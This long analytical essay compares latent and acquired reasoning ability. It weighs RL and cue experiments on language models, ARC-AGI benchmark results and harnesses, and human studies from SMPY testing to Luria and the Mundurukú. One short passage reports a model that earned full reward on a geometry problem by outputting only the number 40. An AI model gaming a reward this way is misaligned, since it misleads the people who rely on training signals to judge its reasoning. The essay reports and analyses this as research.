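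The method failed on a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, where none of the openings tested had any effect. Other researchers have reported that RL improves Llama models less. Llama having less hidden ability to bring out would explain both results, but the right opening may also be one that nobody tried.

### One token in twenty-five

Zhang, Lu and colleagues used harder problems and got a different result. Their base model, Qwen3-4B, solved 10.0 percent of the 120 AIME problems on a single attempt, and its RL version solved 19.3 percent. They then changed the base model's answers in various ways and measured how much of this 9.3-point gain each change recovered.

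Starting every answer with "Alright" raised the base model's score to 13.2 percent, which accounts for 35 percent of the gain. This is a large effect for one word, but it leaves most of the gain unexplained.

They also combined the two models. At each step, they gave both models the answer written so far and compared the next token each rated most likely. The base model continued as usual unless the two tokens differed, in which case the experimenters used the RL model's token. These substitutions occurred at only about 4 percent of positions but raised the score to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain.

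| How the answer was written | Solved in a single attempt | Solved in at least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, using the base model's own favourite token wherever the two disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, using the RL model's token wherever the two disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% | 40.0% |

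This result does not show that the base model had 96 percent of the ability. A chess beginner will win far more games if a grandmaster watches every move and overrules one in twenty-five. She will have chosen nearly all the moves herself, but she has not shown that she could have found the grandmaster's moves.

The RL model likewise determined both when to intervene and which token to write. Answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4 percent is roughly 250 interventions per answer. Each intervention also changed everything the base model wrote afterwards, because a language model continues from the text so far. The resulting answers were nearly twice as long as those the base model wrote on its own.

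The third row of the table tests whether the base model would make the right choices itself. The response starts with "Alright", and at the places where the two models disagree, it uses the base model's most likely token instead of the RL model's. That gained only 1.5 points over "Alright" alone, while the RL model's tokens gained 5.2, so identifying these places was not enough. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also found that the base model's confidence already indicates roughly where RL will change its choices most. The base model therefore mainly lacked the right choices at those places.

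The base model's second or third choice may often have been the right one, and the model would occasionally have written that choice. That would explain why it solved 61.6 percent of the problems when it had 256 attempts, about the same as the RL model's 61.4 percent. (The two models combined solved 67.5 percent.) But the base model will seldom complete a solution that needs dozens of second choices in a row.

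The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but inserting the word by rule made the base model's answers worse. A rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas cut the base model's score to 4.5 percent. Another rule inserted it wherever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. When combined answers solved problems that the base model had never solved alone, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words. The RL model seems to have learned when to stop and check, along with many small choices of wording, and a fixed rule can't reproduce that.

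RL also did more than make the model favour answers it already gave high probability. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this by sampling from the base model in a way that strongly favours such answers. This recovered about 18 percent of RL's gain on MATH-500 but did not consistently recover any on AIME.

The two sets of experiments can be reconciled, because a cue recovers all of RL's gain when the model learned little from RL besides the cue, and less of the gain when the model learned more. Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen model for 300 steps on MATH problems, while the RL model in the AIME experiments was trained for longer and on harder problems. The models also differed in size, and answers in the AIME experiments were limited to a quarter of the length. So the claim that RL only brings out abilities the model already had may be nearly true of one training run and false of another.

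### When training adds something

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems so that they could control everything the models had read. A program generated each problem as a network of quantities, such as the number of elephants in one valley and the number of animals in a zoo. A problem's difficulty was the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach the answer. In pre-training, the models saw only problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

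On problems with up to 10 operations, RL improved accuracy on single attempts but not pass@128, as Yue's group had found. On longer problems, RL also raised pass@128, by up to 42 percent. Training worked best on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. RL extended what the models could do on these longer problems because they had room to improve and the training problems were difficult but within reach.

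The models still needed some relevant pre-training for RL to build on. Another experiment tested whether they could transfer a skill to a new setting, for example from problems about zoos to problems about schools. RL failed to carry the skill over when the new setting made up none of the pre-training data, or only 0.1 percent. When it made up 1 percent, all of it very simple two-operation problems, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. These are tiny models that do only arithmetic, but their full training history is known.

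*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that RL can create a new ability merely by making old ones more reliable. In its example, a problem takes five steps, and a model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. The model then solves the whole problem about 0.24 percent of the time (0.3^5). If training raises its success rate on each step to 70 percent, it solves the whole problem about 17 percent of the time (0.7^5).

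The paper puts the base model in this example at zero successes in 128 attempts, but a 0.24 percent chance per attempt gives at least one success about 27 percent of the time. The argument is stronger for a longer chain. At ten steps, the untrained model's chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts is less than one in a thousand, and the trained model's is about 97 percent. An observer who saw only those two results would think that a new ability had appeared, although the model had only become better at single steps.

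*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tested the idea with four invented systems of algebra. The models practised only single operations, 3,200 for each system, and then attempted problems with two to five operations. Their success rates on these problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the single operations, at 0.69 to 0.96.

Whether the untrained model "had" the ten-step ability depends partly on definition. It had all the component skills but could almost never combine them without a mistake. In the terms used for the gifted child, this is potential rather than latent ability, since no cue or change of conditions short of training would have let it finish a problem. But the training taught it nothing specific to long problems. Yuan and colleagues, cited in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that RL can do more than this and teach a model to combine old skills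 in new ways.

Du and colleagues examined what RL changed inside a small model. They broke the model's activity down into thousands of *features*, components that each respond to a recognisable kind of text, and used the same features throughout training so that they could compare stages. Only about ten changed a lot. Those that grew stronger mostly had to do with layout, such as the start of a new step or the edge of a formula.

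Better formatting can easily be mistaken for better reasoning. Du and colleagues used a strict test that counted an answer only if it was correct and in the required format. A short period of RL raised the score from 5.0 to 17.5 percent, but it also raised the share of answers in the right format from 9 to 53 percent. When they ignored the format, accuracy changed much less. They also produced the same improvement without any RL, by strengthening the formatting features in the original model.

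After another 2,000 steps of training, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. Removing a group of arithmetic reasoning features from the model seriously damaged its mathematics, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of what RL had gained. The experimenters could therefore transfer the layout habits by adding features, but not most of the better reasoning. This suggests that long RL builds up something that adding features can't bring out, though it doesn't show that RL created a feature the model had never had. Du and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues, who reported that prolonged RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

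A model's score on its training problems can rise without its reasoning improving, because RL rewards any correct answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a model that answered a geometry problem about parallel lines with only the number 40, which was correct and earned the full reward. Training on a single very hard problem of this kind sometimes left a model worse at mathematics than before.

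Some methods combine RL with teaching. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes one that finds problems at the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses RL to consolidate what it has learned. This raised pass@256 in models from three families. Because the teacher supplied some of the reasoning, the gain is evidence about the models' potential, not about what they could already do.

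### Twenty-nine worked solutions

Fine-tuning on a few examples lies between a cue and a course of lessons. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, were enough to bring out much better reasoning in a model with 32 billion weights. The same 29 solutions brought small gains or even losses in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. (All three had already had some training in following instructions, so they weren't strictly base models.)

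The small models serve as a control. Because the same lesson helped them so little, the large model must have already had something they lacked, either reasoning it had already learned or a greater ability to learn.

To find out which, researchers could give the large model 29 examples of a skill that could not have been in its training, such as calculating in one of the invented systems of algebra. If it learned that skill just as quickly, its success with the worked solutions would be stronger evidence of efficient learning than of hidden reasoning.

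The large model also improved when the researchers trained only a small add-on with 0.03 percent as many parameters. This makes it less likely that the model did better simply because it had more room to store new material. But 0.03 percent of 32 billion is still about ten million parameters, which is plenty to store the contents of 29 solutions.

### "Chicken"

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason why "Okay" improves Olmo's mathematics by examining the model's training data, which its developers have published. Before any RL, Olmo went through *mid-training*, a late stage of training in which it learned to predict a specially chosen mixture of texts. The mixture contained artificially generated examples of step-by-step reasoning, and 83 percent of these examples began with "Okay".

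To test whether this was the cause, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mixture of ten billion tokens. They then repeated the mid-training twice from the same starting point, once with the original mixture and once with the edited one, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the texts.

When they made the model trained on the original mixture start its answers with "Chicken", it scored 2.4 percent on MATH-500. Asked to factorise an expression, it made up a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited mixture scored 37.2 percent with the same opening, and it solved the factorisation problem and checked its answer. In other contexts it still used the word for a bird or a meal. (Both models had only a tenth of Olmo's normal mid-training, which is why the scores are lower than 78 percent.)

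"Okay" also still worked, and the edited model scored 38.3 percent with it. The word had already helped before mid-training, so the model had probably learned part of the association from the much larger pre-training text. But the edited model hardly ever chose "Okay" on its own. After a full stop and two line breaks, the probability of the word fell from 0.15 to about one in two million.

Wang and colleagues did the same to the 2022 instruction to think "step by step", replacing those words in the mid-training data with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game. Telling the model to "Think duck duck goose" then raised its score on MATH-500 to 17 percent, compared with 6 percent before the edit. "Think step by step" gave 15 percent. Some of the usual instruction's effect may therefore come from the training texts that contain it, and not only from its meaning.

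The edited model tended to do algebra when it saw the word "chicken" because its training data put that word in front of thousands of pieces of reasoning. "Okay" had come to prompt reasoning in Olmo in much the same way. The ability that two tokens brought out was hidden but not built in, because the model had learned it from text. The edit changed the word that introduced the reasoning but not the reasoning itself, so it doesn't show how well Olmo would have done if it had never read those examples.

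## Tests built from unfamiliar problems

Olmo reasoned well after "Okay" because its training text was full of worked reasoning. A tester can reduce the influence of such practice by setting problems the subject hasn't been taught to solve. Success then depends less on prior teaching and more on working out the answer. Psychologists used such tests on children long before anyone used them on language models.

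### A mathematics test meant for 17-year-olds

In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. It gave bright 12-year-olds the mathematics part of the SAT, an exam that American students usually take at about 17, when they apply to college. Tests for 12-year-olds didn't distinguish between these children because they all got nearly everything right, but their SAT scores spread out. In Stanley's small first search, in 1972, two children scored above 700 out of 800. For comparison, college-bound boys in their last year of school averaged 500 in the late 1980s, and girls averaged 453.

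Suppose three notebooks and two pens cost $8, and two notebooks and three pens cost $7. How much do one notebook and one pen cost together? A 17-year-old who has taken algebra can write two equations and solve them by routine. A 12-year-old who hasn't might notice that the two purchases add up to five notebooks and five pens for $15, so one of each costs $3. Both get the mark, but only the younger child had to find a method. Stanley's group therefore treated a high score from a child who had not studied the material as a sign of mathematical reasoning ability.

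The scores predicted later achievement. Benbow and Stanley (1982), in *Consequences in High School and College of Sex Differences in Mathematical Reasoning*, followed up more than 2,000 children from the searches of 1972 to 1974 over five years. Stanley and Benbow (1983), in *SMPY's First Decade*, reported that the SAT, taken in seventh grade, effectively identified students who would do very well in high school. Lubinski and Benbow later ran the study together and followed its members into middle age. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes 2,409 adults whom the study had placed in the top 1 percent 25 years earlier. Those with different abilities at 13 had gone into different kinds of careers and creative work. Another group of 320 had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before they turned 13, and in their early twenties they were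 pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate.

But a child whose father had taught her algebra would also score well at 12 and do well later, so we can't tell from the follow-ups where the ability came from. The study also helped the children it found, for instance by letting them skip ahead in school, which may explain some of their later success.

### Taught at home?

School records show what a class covered, but not what a child learned at home. In *Structure of Intelligence in Intellectually Precocious Children and in Their Parents*, Benbow, Stanley and colleagues (1983) tested children from the top 0.03 percent of their age group along with their parents. The parents scored lower than their children but were still quite bright. Bright parents can pass on genes, but they can also provide puzzles and books and teach tricks for mental arithmetic, so either inherited ability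 or learning at home could explain the finding.

Benbow and Stanley also found that boys scored higher than girls, and they proposed a genetic explanation. Lubinski and Humphreys (1990) recall that most of the published letters in reply were highly critical of it. Even if boys and girls had sat through the same lessons by age 12, they may have practised different things outside school.

Doing well in above-level testing, as psychologists call this method, is therefore good evidence that a child can reason beyond what her school taught her. It is weak evidence that the ability is innate, because much of it may have transferred from other things she learned. To rule out help at home, a tester would want problems that no parent could have seen.

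### Coloured grids

Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, are problems of this kind. The solver has to work out a hidden rule from pairs of coloured grids. Suppose the first grid in a pair has a large red square, a blue bar and a single yellow cell, and the second has only the red square. In the next pair, a large green cross remains and two smaller shapes disappear. The solver then gets a grid with a small red square, a large blue ring and a green bar, and has to draw the grid that goes with it.

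The answer is the blue ring, because the rule is "keep the largest shape". Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists this among the typical rules, along with completing a pattern and moving objects as if gravity pulled them. The first pair also fits "keep the red shape", so a solver who started with that rule has to drop it after seeing the second pair.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. Its makers tested more than 400 untrained people on the puzzles, mostly in San Diego. People averaged about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. When the paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) appeared in May, the best language model scored about 3 percent. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24 percent under tight limits on computing. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's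 Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and in September OpenAI's own results table listed a score of 95 percent.

### Games without instructions

The third version replaces the puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. Each game starts with an easy level that teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned with something new. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

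The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid each person between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game could be included if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, though an ordinary participant would not have solved them all. The participants had probably also used arrow keys before, so they were not completely untrained.

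Scores depend on how many moves a player needs. For each level,

**score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²,**

with a cap slightly above 100 percent. If the human figure is 10 moves, an AI system that takes 20 scores 25 percent for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more.

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends a lot on which human it is compared with. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch in March 2026 that the standard was the second-best of ten players, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.25 percent. The foundation's revised paper of April uses roughly the median player among those who completed the level, and gives the same model 0.50 percent.

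### Notes between moves

That 0.50 percent was the best score at the time. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent. Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same hidden games, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that a harness controls what the model remembers, which tools it has and how its planning is organised. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second harness also kept Astra's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes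 the higher score to the second harness.

OpenAI had already tried similar settings on an older model, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives its result, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
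| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The comparison is only rough. OpenAI measured the 38.3 percent itself and called the improvement a tripling, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so it must have used a different starting score. Still, keeping the reasoning helped both models a great deal, and Astra was far ahead of the older model either way, so the harness can't explain its lead.

Whether the help is fair depends on how much of the solution it contains. Letting a player keep its own reasoning gives it no new information about the rules of the game. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general settings that are open to every user and were not developed for this test, but rules out harnesses that were built to solve it or that contain knowledge of its format. Researchers at Duke University had built such a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from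 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The gain probably owed a lot to the researchers' own understanding of the games, so the 99.9 percent is much better evidence about the model.

With the second harness, which kept reasoning between moves, Astra scored above 98 percent at every setting from medium to maximum reasoning and did best at a setting below the maximum. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6 percent at the medium setting to 62.7 percent at the maximum. Astra may have needed the extra reasoning mainly to work out again what it had already understood a move earlier.

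ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels. This doesn't quite show that Astra reasoned better than the human players. They earned $5 for solving a game and nothing extra for saving moves, so they had no financial reason to avoid pressing a key just to see what happened. Thinking doesn't count as a move, so a system can also reason at length before each key press without losing points.

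Newer models can hardly improve on 99.9 percent. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it promoted results for office work, law and programming, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### Practice on the type of puzzle

Keeping the test puzzles hidden stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still have practised thousands of puzzles of the same type. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how easily this could happen. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the successful reasoning and repeats the process, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses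 these number codes for its colours, but the prompt didn't include them or mention ARC. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material, though we can't tell from this how much it had helped.

A small system shows how far narrow practice can go. Cognizant trained a model with 75 million weights from scratch, using only ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one processor, and it solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version. It knew nothing about anything else. A similar score from a large language model is therefore compatible with a narrow skill at coloured grids. On the second version the small model solved only about 17 percent, so this kind of practice stops paying off as the puzzles get harder. (CompressARC, which learns from one puzzle at a time, is the opposite case, with far less practice and a lower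 score.)

People can also put knowledge of the puzzles into a system directly. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program by Case and Danger that has no neural network. The program searches for short rules, guided by ready-made detectors for features such as objects, and it solved 13.33 percent of the second version's public puzzles.

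The foundation designed the third version with this problem in mind. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the hidden ones deliberately use different mechanics. That makes practice less useful, but a model could still benefit from training on many invented games in the same format. The Decoder points out that Opus 5 was the first record-holder that Anthropic developed after the format became public, though this doesn't show that Anthropic trained it on such games.

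The scoring also ignores what a player knew before the first move. *ARC Prize 2025* had equated efficiency in moves with learning efficiency, but Chollet's own measure divides by a learner's prior knowledge as well as by its experience of the task. If an untrained visitor and a model that has practised on a million similar games both need 12 moves, they get the same score, although the visitor started with far less relevant knowledge and learned far more during the game.

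ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning. The model translated games into algebraic notation and worked out its own equations for reflections. The Decoder reports that researchers had not seen this before. This is abstract reasoning by ordinary standards, but it doesn't show whether the model could reason this way about rules unlike any it had practised.

### Changing the rules

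A tester can look into whether someone has latent ability or only acquired skill by changing the rules of a familiar kind of problem. Someone who has only practised the usual version will tend to give the usual answer.

Researchers had already argued over a test of this kind that used analogies. If *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become? Most people say *ijl*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that language models could solve many analogies of this and other kinds without first being shown examples. Critics suspected that the training data had included similar problems, so they scrambled the alphabet. If the new alphabet begins *k, t, a, q, m* and *kta* becomes *ktq*, then *taq* becomes *tam*. Anyone who mistakenly uses the ordinary alphabet will answer *tar*.

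In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell gave people and three generations of GPT models analogy problems that used scrambled alphabets or alphabets made of symbols. The models' accuracy fell much more than people's did. To check that the models understood the new alphabets, the researchers also asked them which letter came just before or after another. If a model passes this check but still fails the analogy, the cause is probably not that it misread the alphabet.

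Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that their critics had misunderstood some of the original test materials, and that language models could also solve the altered problems. The exchange concerned GPT-3, GPT-4 and related models, which are now several generations old, so we can't infer much about current models from either side's results.

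Witness, a newer, private set of interactive puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning, is closer to the present question. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5, and that its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built around common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. Since no player can discover a game's rules without playing it, the model must have recognised the type of game. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor.

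Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used in training. We would expect this pattern if part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from practice. But the evidence comes from one person's private games, and a lower score in a single game could easily be chance.

Another useful control is to tell the model the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) runs games both with and without the rules supplied, which separates discovering a rule from applying it. It also rewrites the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, to check whether models were failing because they couldn't make sense of the grids. Some of that logic is spatial, so the text versions are not exact copies.

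Astra's notes suggest that it builds a model of each game. ARC Prize says that Astra records the mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and uses them to plan. The foundation calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, was also impressed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is.

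A direct test would let Astra learn a game over five levels, then reverse one of the rules in the sixth. A player who understands the game should notice within a move or two and change plans, while one who relies on practised patterns may keep playing the old way. People would need to play the altered game too, because they also make this mistake.

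## Observations of people without schooling

The people who tried the ARC-AGI-3 games had never played them, but they had presumably been to school, where children spend years solving problems set by someone else. Most humans who ever lived had no schooling. They are the clearest known case of minds with far more potential for abstract reasoning than their way of life revealed.

Fossils of our species go back about 300,000 years, and written mathematics only about 5,000. In *From hominins to humans*, Sterelny (2011) discusses the "major time-lag" that archaeologists debate between the first anatomically modern humans and modern behaviour. The brain may have changed late, in some way that skulls don't record, but a very late change can't explain mathematics. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians reached Australia around 50,000 years ago, perhaps earlier, and had little contact with the peoples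 who later invented written mathematics. Yet Aboriginal Australians can learn algebra as other people do. It is much more likely that humans already had the potential for algebra when these populations separated than that it evolved separately in each of them, with no algebra for selection to work on.

### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought in 1870 that this potential was a serious problem for the theory. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, he argued that natural selection can make an organ only as good as its owner needs it to be. Apes have about a third as much brain as humans. By his figures, the people he called "savages" had at least five-sixths as much as Europeans, yet he believed that their lives required little more thought than an animal's. He compared their hunting to the way a jaguar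 drops saliva into the water to attract fish. He concluded that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's should have been enough for them, and that they had "an instrument beyond the needs of its possessor".

Wallace thought a superior intelligence had guided human evolution for a purpose, much as breeders had produced the London dray-horse. He thought the hairless human back needed the same explanation, because people everywhere cover their backs against cold and rain. In both cases he concluded that the trait had been of no use because he couldn't think of one. Biologists now usually explain the loss of fur by the advantage of sweating in the heat.

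Wallace argued that foragers had the ability but did not use it. He inferred that higher faculties are "always latent" from their appearance "in exceptional cases" in every society. But he also wrote that a forager's brain could do far more "if cultivated and developed". That is a claim about potential rather than existing ability, and his evidence fits either claim.

He was also wrong about how foragers live and talk. For instance, he claimed falsely that their languages have no words for abstract ideas. The American philosopher Wright replied the same year in *Limits of Natural Selection*. In a passage Darwin later quoted, Wright suggested that even slight skill in language might take more brain power than the greatest skill at anything else. If so, whenever foragers held a conversation, they were using most of the brain that Wallace thought idle.

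In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Pinker (2010) gives a fuller answer in two parts. The first is that foraging already demanded a lot of reasoning. Plants and animals rely on defences such as poison, armour and speed, which change only over many generations, while humans can invent a new trap in an afternoon. Pinker quotes an account of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who had smoked an armadillo to death in its burrow but couldn't find the body. One of them knotted the end of a long vine, pushed it down the hole and twirled it while the others listened for the knot with their ears to the ground. He then broke the vine off at the entrance and laid the same length along the ground above the burrow. They dug where they had heard the knot and found the armadillo on the first try.

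The vine helps because a length is the same above ground as below, whatever the vine or animal, and using that fact is abstract reasoning by most definitions. But Pinker adds that hunters inherit some of their know-how and improvise the rest. If the man with the vine had learned the trick from his father, he was using an acquired skill and didn't have to work it out himself.

The second part of Pinker's answer is that people can apply reasoning about space and force to other subjects. We say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, and also that a meeting went from 3:00 to 4:00. The same inferences carry over too. If a parcel moves from one town to another, it is now in the second and was not there before. Likewise, if Michael gives the parcel to Lisa, she now owns it and did not before. Children extend words this way without copying adults. One asked, "Can I have any reading behind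 the dinner?", using "behind", a word for place, to mean "after".

Pinker also thinks that Wallace overstated the puzzle, because abstract reasoning doesn't come easily to people. Without teaching, their understanding of physics resembles a medieval theory of motion, and in most times and places people have counted only "one", "two" and "many". Some people still invented modern science and mathematics, and he holds that everyone can learn them.

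On Pinker's account, foragers constantly reasoned about animals, plants and each other. That is more plausible than Wallace's account, and the difference matters when judging other large-brained species, including orcas, whose potential one author inferred partly from the example of human foragers. If Pinker was right, an observer should find traces of a species' potential in how the animals get their food and deal with one another, whereas on Wallace's account everyday behaviour might show none of it.

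### Bears in the far north

In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria travelled to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia to study how well people reason about things of no practical use, which hunting stories can't show. The government was then opening schools and forcing farmers into collectives. Luria interviewed villagers who couldn't read and others who had had a little schooling. In one problem, he told them that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are.

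A 37-year-old man from a remote village said he didn't know. He explained that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that each place had its own animals. When the interviewer pressed him to go by what he had just heard, he replied that only somebody who had been there could answer. Villagers with some schooling usually said "white". Luria concluded that schooling and changes in how people live and work lead them to reason from the words of a problem alone.

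But the same man could reason about places he had never seen. Luria told him that cotton grows only where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow in England. He again said he didn't know, because he had never been beyond his region. Then he added that cotton would grow there if the land was good, but not if it was damp and poor.

The American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole reinterpreted such answers after working in Liberia. They and their colleagues had told Kpelle villagers that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that a certain Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, and asked whether he was a Kpelle man. One villager explained that he could answer if he knew Mr Smith, but he had never met him, so he couldn't. He was reasoning from a premise, but it was his own. Scribner found that people who stuck to the information in the problem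 nearly always reached the right conclusion, whether or not they had been to school. Those who went wrong had mostly drawn on what they knew of the world.

On this reading, the villagers could draw the inference but declined to reason only from the stated facts. Pupils reason this way every day, but it is strange in ordinary life, where a sensible person doesn't vouch for the colour of bears he has never seen. Still, a refusal doesn't demonstrate the ability, and some of those who refused may have been unable to follow the argument.

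A fairer test would make it natural to accept the premises. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris tried this in Brazil and reported the results in 2005. Unschooled adults reasoned more accurately when the researchers presented the premises as facts about a distant planet. Setting the problem on another planet doesn't teach logic, so the adults must already have been able to make the inference. That supports Scribner and Cole, at least for short problems with two premises.

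### Geometry without lessons

Picture tests avoid this difficulty because participants don't have to accept a premise on a stranger's word. The linguist Pierre Pica took two such tests to the Mundurukú of Brazil, most of whom had little or no schooling and no rulers, compasses or maps. *Core Knowledge of Geometry in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (Dehaene, Izard and colleagues, 2006) reports the results. The first test had 45 slides of six pictures each. Five of the six shared a geometrical property, such as parallel lines, and participants had to point to the "weird" or "ugly" one. They chose correctly 66.8 percent of the time, compared with the 16.6 percent expected from guessing. Mundurukú adults and children did as well as American children, but American adults did better.

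In the second test, three containers stood in a triangle on the ground, with an object hidden in one of them. Participants faced away from the containers and looked at a sheet of paper showing three shapes, one marked with a star. They then turned round and searched. They chose the right container first 71 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing, and did equally well when the paper was turned at an angle to the real layout.

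The Mundurukú did badly on slides about transformations, such as a triangle and its mirror image. Dehaene and colleagues point out that these slides require a second-order judgement, because the viewer must work out how one shape turns into the other and then judge what kind of change that is. American children tended to find the same slides hard, so lack of schooling is probably not the main reason for the poor results. Static pictures may also be a poor way to show a transformation. Even so, the evidence for untrained ability is weakest on the slides that come closest to testing relations between relations.

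In a later experiment, reported in *Flexible intuitions of Euclidean geometry in an Amazonian indigene group*, Izard, Pica and colleagues (2011) asked 30 Mundurukú about things no one can experience, such as a line that never ends. They described a flat world without edges and another shaped like a ball. In both worlds, villages stood for points, and paths that ran straight ahead for ever stood for lines. The participants answered 21 questions about each world, such as whether a path through a village could avoid ever crossing another path. Adults were right 93.1 percent of the time about the flat world and 71.5 percent about the round one. Their most common mistake was to say that some straight paths on the ball never cross, a mistake American adults made slightly more often.

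The same people also completed triangles. They saw two corners, with arrows pointing towards a third that was out of sight, and had to show where the third corner was and how wide its angle would be. On the flat world, where the correct total is 180 degrees, the two given angles and the estimated one added up to an average of between 179.9 and 184.1 degrees for Mundurukú adults, Mundurukú children, American adults and French schoolchildren alike. On the ball the totals were larger, as they are for real triangles on a sphere.

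The experimenters spent a few minutes describing the worlds and let people practise on two triangles with feedback, but didn't mention any rule about angles. The Mundurukú language has no words for "parallel" or "right angle", so a visitor who listened to everyday talk could easily have missed the ability. The results are good evidence of latent ability, not only of potential.

The origin of the ability is much less clear. Izard and colleagues also tested American children of five and six with no geometry lessons. They estimated the third angle only from the distance between the two corners and ignored the angles they could see, so the full ability isn't there at six. It may be built in and appear late, or people may learn it from experience of space so general that everyone has it. Izard's group had no evidence to decide between the two. *The statistical shape of geometric reasoning* describes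 the same long-standing disagreement, in which Plato and Kant favored innate ideas and Helmholtz and Poincaré favored experience. The paper also cites growing evidence that people reason intuitively by simulating the physical world. The Mundurukú travel between scattered villages by boat and on foot, which must give them plenty of practice at imagining paths.

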